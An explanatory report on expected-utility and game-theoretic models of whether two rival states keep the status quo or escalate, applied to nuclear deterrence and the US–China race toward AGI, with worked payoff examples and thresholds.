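# Comparing the status quo with escalation in models of conflict between two states

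## The choice being modelled and the ideas it rests on

In a common kind of model of international conflict, each of two rival states can either keep the status quo or escalate. The modeller puts a value on each possible outcome, estimates how likely it is, and works out which option is worth more to each state. Strategists built such models for nuclear crises during the Cold War. Political scientists later used them to explain why wars begin, and since 2025 researchers have applied them to the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced AI.

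An exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation, illustrates the choice without putting numbers on it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which players advise the US president. They read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, within twelve months. Later, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players more worried about the technology's safety were ready to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with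 China. All the players had read the same reports, but they valued the possible outcomes differently.

### The parts of a model

To turn that argument into a model, an analyst writes down who is choosing, what each side can do, what outcomes may follow, how much each side values them and how probable they are. The players are two states, and the model treats each as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out disagreements among a president's advisers. If each state has two options, there are four possible combinations of choices. One combination can lead to several outcomes, since an attack may succeed or fail, so the model assigns a probability to each outcome.

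A payoff is a number that represents how much a state values an outcome. It has to cover everything the state cares about, from trade to survival. The payoff from the status quo, in which neither state escalates, is usually written Q. It has to reflect the future that restraint leads to as well as present conditions. Q may be low even for a government at peace if it expects its rival to dominate it in five years.

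The analyst must also specify what each state knows and when it moves. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose simultaneously. Neither knows the other's choice, but both hold the same beliefs about the benefits and dangers of AGI. If one country moved first and the other observed its choice, the same payoffs could produce a different result.

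The expected utility of an option is the sum of the payoffs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose two cafés on the same street close at six, and each owner is deciding whether to stay open until nine. The street's evening trade is worth €160 on a dry night and €40 on a wet one, and the two are equally likely. Staying open costs €30 in wages. If only one café stays open, it takes all the trade; if both do, they split it equally. Assume for now that the owners value outcomes only by the money they make. The expected utility of staying open alone is ½ × (160 − 30) + ½ × (40 − 30) = 70. If the rival also stays open, it is ½ × (80 − 30) + ½ × (20 − 30) = 20. Closing at six brings in nothing extra, so its expected utility is 0.

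A payoff matrix sets out what each side gets for every combination of choices, here with café A's figure first:

| | Café B closes at six | Café B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **Café A closes at six** | 0, 0 | 0, 70 |
| **Café A stays open** | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

A does better by opening whether B closes (70 against 0) or opens (20 against 0). Opening is therefore A's dominant choice, the option that is better whatever the other side does, and the same holds for B. Both cafés opening is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), uses the same test to find which outcomes are stable.

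An outcome can be stable even when neither side has a dominant choice. Suppose both owners are so short of cash that losing €10 on a wet night would mean missing the rent, so each counts the loss as −60 instead of −10. Opening against an open rival is now worth ½ × 50 + ½ × (−60) = −5, which is worse than closing. Opening alone is still worth 70. Neither option dominates now, and there are two equilibria, each with one café open and the other shut. Nothing in the matrix makes one more likely than the other. The weather, wages and takings are the same as before; only the owners' attitude to a loss has changed. Models of states can likewise produce opposite results from the same military facts, and the payoffs are the first place to look for the reason.

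### From nuclear strategy to AI

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the founding book of game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, in 1944. Strategists then found an urgent use for it in the nuclear rivalry. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on threats and bargaining became a starting point for deterrence theory. International relations scholars applied these tools beyond nuclear strategy. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 about the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight costly wars when a bargain would leave both better off.

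Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of competing AI developers in 2016. Later work treated governments as the players. Leading AI companies had by then made AGI an explicit goal, and the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership in the field. If AGI could quickly upset the balance of power, it would revive the old questions about striking first and trusting a rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) justifies the use of game theory by analogy with the early nuclear age. Some researchers who studied conflict between states have also turned to AI. Fearon and Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, both contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk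 and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw lessons for AI policy from the developments that steadied the superpowers' nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

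### Three acts called escalation

Writers on AI rivalry use "escalation", or an equivalent term, for three quite different acts. The mildest is speeding up one's own AI development. In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Neither country interferes with anything the other owns. In the status quo, both keep building AI at the baseline pace.

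Even within this sense, the reference point differs between models. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* the two options are to race, which means continuing development with standard safety measures, and to pause, which means halting it temporarily. Carrying on as usual counts as restraint in the RAND model but is close to the aggressive option in the later one. Any comparison of whether "restraint" is stable in the two models therefore has to account for the word referring to different actions in each.

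A state can also sabotage its rival's project. Root models the United States and China as choosing whether to do this, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance. Here the status quo is that each state leaves the other's projects alone, though both may be developing AI as fast as they can. An all-out race can therefore be escalation in one model and the status quo in another. Unlike racing, sabotage slows AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as a kind of racing, arguing that mutual deterrence slows both sides down.

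Armed attack is the most serious of these acts, whether it is a missile strike on a data centre or a general war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the prospect of AGI could lead states to launch such an attack. The status quo in such a model is peace, which may include a good deal of racing to develop AI and some hacking.

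| Escalation means | The status quo is then | Works using this sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating one's own AI development | Both develop at an ordinary pace, or both pause | Abraham and colleagues; *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* |
| Sabotaging the rival's project | Each leaves the other's projects alone, at whatever speed they run | Root; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Armed attack | Peace, with or without a race | Burdette and Demelash |

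The line between sabotage and armed attack is blurred because MAIM ranges from covert tampering and cyberattacks to physical strikes as a last resort. The difference still matters for the payoffs, and a model that gives both acts the same payoff leaves out that difference. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks on a rival's AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that strikes with missiles and bombs are the most dangerous option.

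A result about one kind of escalation does not carry over to another. Root's simplest model and one case of Abraham and colleagues' model are both prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each side does better by escalating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. The two states end up sabotaging each other in Root's model and accelerating in the other. These problems need different remedies even though the games have the same structure. Hardening data centres against intruders, for example, might stop the sabotage but leave the race unchanged.

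*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works through a sharper case. Take a state weighing a nuclear first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, V the value of success, D the damage if the strike fails and the enemy retaliates, and I a fixed cost of acting. If waiting means survival, which the model sets at zero, the strike pays only when

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or equivalently V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

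With π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than 120 to justify a first strike. If the damage doubles to 200, the threshold rises to 220. A more damaging war makes a first strike less attractive, which is the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the paper's model of the AGI race, by contrast, D has no effect on the threshold for deploying AGI. The model assumes that a state which waits does nothing to make a global catastrophe less likely, so the expected damage is the same for both options and cancels out.

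That cancellation holds only if the assumption behind it does. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the shared danger arises only if at least one country accelerates, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm would be great enough. So we can't take reassurance about an AI race from the nuclear result, or use the bleak result about deployment to judge whether fear of disaster would deter a missile strike.

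### Preventive and preemptive attack

When escalation means an attack, its timing changes what the attacker is comparing. A preemptive attack is meant to land before an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Israel's strike on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967 is the standard example. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981.

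A state considering preemption compares striking first with being struck. It needs to know the enemy's present plans, and if an attack is certain, it must judge how much better it is to go first. Even then it may hold back, as Israel did in October 1973, when it decided against preempting Egypt, despite the military advantages, because of the political harm this would do abroad. A state considering prevention compares fighting now with a future in which it may have to fight on worse terms, or may never have to fight at all. Its intelligence services have to forecast the rival's strength and intentions years ahead. International law has traditionally accepted a truly preemptive strike as self-defence and usually rejected a preventive one.

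Attacking a rival merely for nearing AGI would be preventive on these definitions, because no attack by the rival is imminent. There is also no equivalent of troops massing at a border. CNAS warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise finds no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack.

The literature does not use "preventive" and "preemptive" consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues use "preventive sabotage" in the usual sense. Root includes "preemptive strikes" among the dangers on the path to AGI, though the term fits only if the other side is about to attack. The "preemption" in the title of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* means deploying AGI before a competitor does, which involves no attack.

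### Prediction and advice

An analyst can use a model of this kind to predict what states will do or to advise them on what they should do. The arithmetic is the same for both, but the inputs differ. Suppose that a leader is 90 per cent sure that a raid will succeed, while the best available evidence puts the chance at 50 per cent. An analyst forecasting the leader's behaviour should use 90 per cent, even though it is mistaken, while one advising the leader should use 50. Advice can also be sound even if every government ignores it, whereas a forecast fails if states don't behave as predicted.

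Abraham and colleagues offer both advice and a forecast. Their stated purpose is to let policymakers compare strategies, but they also conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate. That forecast depends on how governments perceive the benefits and risks of AGI. If governments overrate the advantage of reaching AGI first, the forecast could come true and acceleration could still be a mistake.

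Crisis exercises such as the one with the Chinese AGI programme have a more modest aim. In a report on 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The players' arguments are good evidence of which beliefs push people towards caution or aggression, but they cannot show how likely a real president would be to order an attack after receiving a report about a rival.

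## How the payoffs are set

An analyst modelling a disagreement like the one among RAND's players lists the outcomes and ranks them from one state's point of view. If chance plays a part, the analyst also gives the outcomes numbers that show how strongly the state prefers one to another. Published models often give only the final numbers, although much of the judgement goes into choosing them.

### Listing and ranking the outcomes

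The list of outcomes limits what a state in the model can care about. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has three outcomes for each state. In a safe win it achieves supremacy and stays safe, in a safe loss the rival wins but the state survives, and in a catastrophe safety fails and both are ruined. An analyst who merged the last two into one "defeat" could not represent a government that would accept second place to avoid ruin. Outcomes also need enough detail to distinguish winning a concession by threats from winning it after a month of bombing, unless the model counts the losses from the bombing somewhere else.

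Ordinal payoffs record only the order of the outcomes, so the size of the numbers means nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of three options scored 3, 2 and 1, which could be rescored 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 and still represent the same preferences.

Some results depend only on the order of the payoffs. Café A earned 70 by opening alone, 20 if both cafés opened and 0 by closing. Opening would still be its dominant choice if those payoffs were 1,000, 5 and −8, because finding a dominant choice only requires knowing which of two numbers is larger. The prisoner's dilemma also needs only a ranking, in which each state most prefers escalating alone, followed by mutual restraint, mutual escalation and holding back alone. In a single round, the size of the gaps between these payoffs doesn't affect the result.

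A ranking of outcomes is not enough when a state has to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose that a state prefers victory to the status quo and the status quo to defeat, and that an attack is equally likely to end in victory or defeat. If the three outcomes are scored 3, 2 and 1, the attack has an expected utility of 2, the same as the status quo, so the state is indifferent. If victory is scored 10 instead, the attack's expected utility is 5.5 and the state should attack. If victory is scored 2.1, the attack's expected utility is only 1.55 and the state should keep the status quo. The ranking is the same in all three cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) entry uses a similar reversal to show that expected utilities calculated from ordinal numbers are meaningless.

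When there are only two possible outcomes, ranking them is enough to choose between risky options. Suppose someone has to cross one of two bridges, with a 10 per cent risk of death from falling rocks on one and a 20 per cent risk of death from cobras on the other. They should choose the bridge with the rocks, and they don't need to measure how much better living is than dying. A ranking may not be enough when a third outcome lies between the other two, as the status quo usually does in models of conflict.

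### Measuring strength of preference

At the beginning of the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others doubted that anyone could measure how much more a person prefers one outcome to another. If you choose tea over coffee, we learn that you prefer tea, but not by how much. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, explains how Frank Ramsey answered them in 1926 and how von Neumann published a simpler version in his 1944 book with Morgenstern. Both looked at choices between gambles, which reveal more than choices between certain outcomes.

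In von Neumann's method, often called the standard gamble, the analyst first assigns any two numbers to the best and worst outcomes, with the higher number for the better one. The chooser then compares getting the middle outcome for certain with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability x and the worst otherwise. The analyst varies x until the chooser is indifferent, and the gamble's expected utility at that x is the middle outcome's payoff.

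In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's value is therefore three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

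Payoffs obtained in this way are cardinal, which means that the relative sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. In the same way, "victory is worth twice as much as the status quo" has no meaning unless the zero is specified. The choice of scale doesn't affect the comparison between the status quo and escalation, because switching from one such scale to another never changes which option has the higher expected utility.

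The method doesn't put the two states' payoffs on a common scale. Both states may score the status quo at 60 even if one is delighted with it and the other sees it only as the best of several bad outcomes. Adding the two payoffs in a cell of the matrix to find the best overall result therefore requires a further assumption about how one state's gains compare with the other's.

Expected utility is used to find the payoffs, which are then used to calculate expected utility. According to the textbook, this isn't circular because the method can fail, so using it is a substantive assumption. The method works only if the chooser can compare any two options and has preferences that don't form a cycle. Replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one must not make the gamble worse, and splitting a gamble into stages must not matter if the final chances are the same. There must also be a gamble that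 the chooser finds exactly as good as the middle outcome. A government that refused any risk of annihilation, however small, would violate that last condition, in effect giving annihilation an infinitely negative payoff. A cabinet whose members disagree may have no single set of preferences to measure.

In practice, analysts choose payoffs that seem reasonable rather than asking governments about a series of hypothetical wars. The method is still useful for checking them, because any three payoffs imply a gamble that the state would supposedly accept, and people can judge whether a real government would accept it.

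### A scale for one state's choice

Take a state that is deciding whether to escalate against its rival, with these payoffs:

| Symbol | Value | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | Escalation succeeds, before counting the cost of the conflict |
| Q | 60 | The status quo continues |
| L | 10 | Escalation fails, before counting the cost of the conflict |
| k | 15 | The cost of the conflict, paid win or lose |

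The numbers are invented, but the standard gamble gives them a meaning. A Q of 60 means that the state would be indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a five-in-nine chance of success and a four-in-nine chance of failure, leaving out the losses from conflict itself, since 5/9 × 100 + 4/9 × 10 = 60. In a real conflict, those losses take 15 off either outcome, so success is worth 85 and failure −5. The negative value has no special significance because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius.

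Q, the state's payoff from the status quo, includes its trade with its rival, its present security and the position it expects to hold in future. Because that future position is uncertain, Q is itself an expected utility. Suppose the state values a continuation of the present balance at 70 and domination by its rival at 20. If it thinks the first has an 80 per cent chance and the second a 20 per cent chance, then Q = 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. If it comes to think the two outcomes are equally likely, Q drops to 45.

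The cost k covers casualties, damage from retaliation and trade lost because of the conflict. Covert sabotage might have a small k and a missile strike a very large one. Using the same k for victory and defeat keeps the arithmetic simple, but the losing side often suffers more, and L must then include the extra harm. The same harm should not be counted in both k and the outcome values V and L. If V and L already include the permanent loss of trade with the rival, for example, k should leave it out.

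### Adding up a payoff from its parts

Some modellers build each payoff as a sum of separate terms. *Navigating the Frontier Model Arms Race*, a self-published and undated web page with an interactive simulator, shows how this works and how it can go wrong. It has no standing as evidence about states. It borrows from Herman Kahn's 44-rung ladder of escalation and Jervis's work on misperception, and it gives each option a formula:

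U(status quo) = β + α₁C + α₂S − γ₁H

U(escalation) = π − λC + γ₂H + δI

C is coupling, or how much the rivals depend on each other. S is signalling, or communication meant to show that defensive moves are not threats. H is uncertainty about the other side, and I is the imbalance of power between the rivals. β stands for the ordinary economic benefits of peace and π for the appeal of conquest. The remaining Greek letters are weights that set how much each factor counts.

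The simulator displays coupling at 20 per cent, signalling at 30, uncertainty at 80 and imbalance at 60, along with the verdict "escalation risk high", but it doesn't display the weights. If every weight is 1, the status quo is worth β + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.8 = β − 0.3, and escalation is worth π − 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 = π + 1.2. Peace then requires β − π to be greater than 1.5. If every weight is one half, the threshold falls to 0.75. With the same displayed settings, two rivals for whom β − π is 1 would therefore escalate under the first set of weights and stay at peace under the second.

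The result therefore depends mostly on the weights, and the page gives no source for them. They would have to convert dependence, communication, uncertainty and imbalance into a common unit of value. An analyst could try to estimate them from trade-offs, for instance by asking officials how much extra uncertainty about the rival they would tolerate in return for closer economic ties. Coupling also appears in both formulas, as a benefit of peace and as a penalty for escalating, so the comparison counts the same trade twice if both terms refer to it.

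The formulas also leave out the probability that an attack succeeds, so π has to represent the whole appeal of conquest, whether an attack would almost certainly work or almost certainly fail. The rival's choice is missing too. The page's chart labelled "Utility Payoff Matrix" compares two totals for a single actor, so it can't show whether restraint would be wise if the other side were about to escalate.

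The page's condition for peace is also odd, because it requires the status quo to be worth more than the maximum potential payoff of escalation, rather than the expected payoff used in the usual comparison. On the scale above, escalation can bring at most 100 − 15 = 85, so a status quo worth 60 fails the page's test. Yet if the attack had only a one-in-ten chance of success, its expected utility would be 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × (−5) = 4, far less than 60. As a forecast, the page's rule would predict escalation by almost any state that could gain something from a lucky victory. It makes more sense as a very cautious standard for diplomats, because a state that values peace more than certain victory has no reason to attack, even if it misjudges the odds.

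### Is defeat as bad as catastrophe?

A single assumption about how bad one outcome is can matter a great deal, even in a more careful model. In work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that would let a state prove how it had used them. *Part III* of their report on these "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models an agreement between two states that relies on such chips to limit dangerous AI development. Each state can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other side detects a breach, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to develop AI.

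They set the value of the working agreement at 1. Let u be the value of winning the race, d the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the probability that the state which broke the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race is worth 0 and so is catastrophe, which may mean nuclear war or a loss of control over AI. Breaking the agreement is then worth w(1 − d)u, and the agreement is stable if

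w(1 − d)u < 1.

Their main example has u = 1.5 and d = 0.1. The agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74, so a state would need odds of about three to one in its favour to be tempted to break it. They argue that fast detection would keep w much closer to one half, because the other side could start racing almost at once. Rules enforced by the chips themselves could be riskier, because a state that secretly found a way round them might build up a long lead while its rival's chips were still locked.

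The 10 per cent figure for d draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie doubled that, reasoning that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and that lesser catastrophes also matter. The figure for u is a compromise. If states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, u would be between 2 and 10. If they cared little for anything beyond what they already hold, it would be close to 1. The choice matters a great deal, because setting u to 2 reduces the limit on w from 0.74 to 0.56. The payoff from the agreement can also change, since a state that is behind could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

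In a standard gamble, a state that values catastrophe at 0, the agreement at 1 and winning at 1.5 is indifferent between the agreement and a two-thirds chance of winning with a one-third chance of catastrophe. If the value of winning, u, is 10, the state would accept a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe for a 10 per cent chance of winning. It's hard to imagine a government taking either gamble if catastrophe meant nuclear war. It's easier to imagine one accepting a one-third risk of losing the race. But the model gives defeat and catastrophe the same payoff, so the same u has to describe the state's attitude to both risks.

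Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the equal payoffs are probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They add that correcting this could make breaking the agreement more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. If the value of defeat rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × [1.5w + 0.5(1 − w)], which is less than 1 only if w is below 0.61. The state has less to fear from losing the race, so it needs less confidence of winning to enter it. If the risk of catastrophe were 30 per cent, the same change would lower the limit on w only from 0.95 to 0.93.

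There is another way to make catastrophe worse than defeat, and it has the opposite effect. Leave defeat at 0 and lower catastrophe to −1:

| | Catastrophe | Defeat | Agreement | Winning | Agreement is stable if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie's example | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| Defeat is less bad | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| Catastrophe is worse | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.81 |

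The last two rows rank the four outcomes in the same order, but one makes the agreement more fragile than in the original example and the other makes it sturdier. Knowing that states would rather lose than be destroyed is therefore not enough to settle whether they would keep such an agreement. An analyst also has to specify how large the gap is and where defeat lies between catastrophe and the present balance.

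In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a safe win is worth 1. The value of a safe loss depends on the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from catastrophe is a separate quantity that can be greater than 1, so losing control of AI can be much worse than living under a rival's supremacy. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, the state that comes second gets approximately nothing, and the paper describes its fate as "certain doom".

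An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard guaranteed defeat as worse. This can hold even if they think catastrophe is worse than defeat. Suppose victory is worth 100, defeat 10 and catastrophe 0. A race with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance of victory is worth 20, which is better than certain defeat. If defeat is worth 30, the same race is a mistake. The argument therefore requires defeat to be almost as bad as catastrophe, which depends on how the winner would use its power. A state that expected to keep its independence after defeat and share in the new medicines and economic growth would have much less reason to race than one that expected to lose its sovereignty.

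## When escalation pays for one state

Consider again the state that values success at 100, failure at 10 and the status quo at 60, and that pays 15 for the conflict whatever happens. Suppose for now that its rival's behaviour is fixed, so that only one state has a decision to make. If escalation succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is

pV + (1 − p)L − k.

Escalation is the better choice when this is greater than Q. Collecting the terms in p gives p(V − L) > Q − L + k. Since success is better than failure, V − L is positive and we can divide by it. The threshold probability, above which escalation beats the status quo, is therefore

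p* = (Q − L + k) / (V − L).

With the numbers above, p* is 65/90, or about 0.72. A state that gives itself a 70 per cent chance of success should hold back, because escalation is worth 58 and the status quo is worth 60. At 75 per cent, escalation is worth 62.5, and the state should go ahead.

The formula is simpler if victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, the scale used for war in a set of Florida State University lecture notes that follow James Fearon. The expected utility of fighting is then the chance of winning minus the cost, and p* is Q + k. In the example, the status quo is worth 0.56 on this scale, the same five-ninths found with the standard gamble, and the cost of conflict adds 0.17 to p*.

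Changing one payoff at a time shows how far each can move the threshold:

| Change to the example | p* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| The cost of conflict, k, doubles to 30 | 0.89 |
| The status quo, Q, is worth only 40 | 0.50 |
| Success, V, is worth only 80 | 0.93 |
| Failure, L, is worth 40 | 0.58 |
| The cost of conflict, k, rises to 45 | No chance is high enough |

The formula gives 1.06 in the last row, but a probability can't exceed 1. Victory would bring 100 − 45 = 55, less than the 60 the state already has, so the state does better not to fight even if it is certain to win. This happens whenever k is greater than V − Q. A state satisfied with its position has a small V − Q, so a moderate k is enough to rule out an attack.

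So the status quo is the better choice when it is valuable, when conflict would badly harm even the winner, when victory would add little, or when success is doubtful. Policies meant to prevent an attack, including the proposals for deterring attacks on AI projects, change one or more of these factors. Making defeat milder encourages an attack, as the fifth row shows, because the attacker risks less.

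The formula also explains why a state might attack when it will probably lose. If the status quo is worth only 20, p* falls to 0.28, and a state with a one-in-three chance of success should attack. p* can fall without any change in the military balance. When the state in the example came to think that domination by its rival was as likely as a continuation of the present balance, Q dropped from 60 to 45, which lowered p* to 0.56. If Q fell below L − k, which is −5 here, the state would do better to fight even if it was sure to fail.

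Q may be low for a leader even when it is not low for the country. In *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita suggests that John F. Kennedy risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba because he feared impeachment if he did nothing, although he knew that the missiles hardly changed the strategic situation. If so, an analyst who based Q only on the military balance would have set Kennedy's threshold too high.

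### Attitudes to risk

Two states with the same prospects can have different thresholds because one is more willing to gamble. The Florida State University lecture *War and Power* defines a state as risk-averse if it would rather keep what it has than take a fifty-fifty gamble between winning and losing equal amounts of territory. A state is risk-neutral if it is indifferent, and risk-prone if it prefers the gamble.

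The lecture represents this with a curve. A state that controls a share x of a disputed province gets utility equal to x raised to the power ρ (rho). If ρ is 1, utility rises in a straight line with territory and the state is risk-neutral. If ρ is less than 1, the curve flattens as x grows, so each further piece of land adds less utility than the one before. If ρ is greater than 1, the curve steepens and each further piece adds more.

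Suppose that the state holds half the province, and that a war would leave it with either all of it or none:

| Attitude | ρ | Utility of holding half | p* if war is free | p* if war costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Risk-prone | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The risk-averse state values the half it holds at 0.71 and the half it lacks at only 0.29, so it needs good odds before it will risk the first to gain the second. The risk-prone state cares much more about gaining the other half.

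The payoffs in the formula for p* already reflect the curvature of the government's utility function. An analyst who then raised the threshold because the government is cautious would be counting the caution twice. Barry O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, mentions an exam question in which a risk-averse person can have either a certain outcome with a utility of 100 or a fifty-fifty gamble with an expected utility of 100. Most students want to say that the person will take the certain outcome, but the person is indifferent.

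O'Neill thinks some scholars of foreign policy have made a similar mistake. They took the British and French intervention at Suez in 1956 as a sign that those governments were risk-acceptant, because intervening was the less predictable course. But a cautious government will also choose the less predictable course if its expected utility is higher, and Britain may have intervened because it valued the canal more.

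O'Neill's deeper worry is that the curve needs a measurable quantity on its horizontal axis. Territory qualifies because it comes in equal units, such as square kilometres. Most decisions about war involve several aims, such as security, prestige and domestic support, that have no common unit.

Even when outcomes can be measured, whether someone looks risk-seeking or risk-averse can depend on which measure the analyst picks. O'Neill imagines someone investing $10,000 for ten years, with a utility equal to the annual interest rate raised to the power 1.5. This investor would prefer an even chance of 10 or 30 per cent interest to a certain 20 per cent, and so looks risk-seeking when outcomes are measured in interest rates. In dollars, the gamble leads to about $26,000 or $138,000. The same investor would prefer a certain $82,000, roughly the average of those sums, to the gamble, and so looks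 risk-averse when outcomes are measured in dollars.

His remedy is to compare decision-makers with each other instead of with a neutral standard. If two governments face the same choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with two results, the more risk-averse one has the higher "critical probability", which this report calls p*. Comparing their values of p* is therefore enough to rank the two governments by risk aversion.

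The exact shape of the curve can also matter. *War and Power* reworks a 1992 model by Woosang Kim and James Morrow in which a declining state must decide how long to keep resisting a rising one. With the curve used above, a declining state that is more willing to gamble generally resists for longer. With Kim and Morrow's curve, which also runs from risk-averse to risk-prone, such a state gives in sooner over most of the range they thought realistic. *War and Power* finds no decisive reason to prefer either curve. A claim that cautious states are more peaceful, or less, may therefore depend on a choice of formula that nobody has checked against evidence.

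### Bueno de Mesquita's theory of war

All the payoffs so far have been invented, but Bueno de Mesquita tried to estimate them for real states from historical records. His 1980 article, *An Expected Utility Theory of International Conflict*, proposes that leaders start wars or serious disputes only if they expect to gain from them. His book *The War Trap* (1981) develops the theory at length.

*War*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, describes how the book's calculation works, in a slightly simplified form. It needs three kinds of data:

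- **Power.** Each country gets a score between 0 and 1 for its share of the world total of things such as population, metal production, fuel consumption and military spending.
- **Distance.** A country's power counts for less the further it has to project it.
- **Alliances.** For each pair of countries, the correlation between their sets of military alliances, from −1 to 1, stands in for how far they agree on policy.

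Bueno de Mesquita calculates the probability of winning, P, from power and distance, and the payoffs from alliances. He assumes that the winner can impose its policies on the loser, so the payoff from winning is what a country would gain if its opponent adopted all of its alliances, and the payoff from losing is what it would lose by adopting all of its opponent's. The expected utility of war is then P × (gain from winning) + (1 − P) × (loss from losing), where the loss is a negative number. Because the gain and loss are changes from the status quo, the status quo is worth zero, and a country has a reason to attack only if the expected utility of war is positive.

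Suppose that country A has 6 per cent of the world's power and B has 4 per cent, after allowing for distance, and that A's chance of winning is its share of their combined power, 0.6. Their alliances have a correlation of 0.2, which is 0.8 short of full agreement. If A gains 0.8 by winning and loses 0.8 by losing, its expected gain from war is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, and B's is −0.16, so A might attack but B should not.

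With only two countries, however, the alliance figures don't affect who has a reason to attack. The gain and the loss are the same size, so the total is positive whenever P is above one half, and the weaker side never starts a war. In the earlier formula, this means that conflict itself adds no further loss and the status quo is exactly halfway between victory and defeat, so the desperate state with a Q of 20 can't appear.

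The book adds further terms to the theory for other countries that may join in. Bueno de Mesquita deduces that a weak state without allies can't rationally attack a stronger one that also has none, but might attack a stronger one that is counting on its allies. Entropic Thoughts explains that a country that sides with some states distances itself from others, which may help an attacker for reasons of their own. The book's example is the Crimean War, which outside powers fought "not for Turkey, but against Russia".

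He also concludes that serious conflict is more likely between very close allies than between enemies. Enemies already disagree about nearly everything, so their relations can hardly get worse. Close allies can only drift apart, and one may use force to stop the other from leaving, as both superpowers did during the Cold War. Such a state is well off now but expects to be worse off later, which lowers the value of the status quo.

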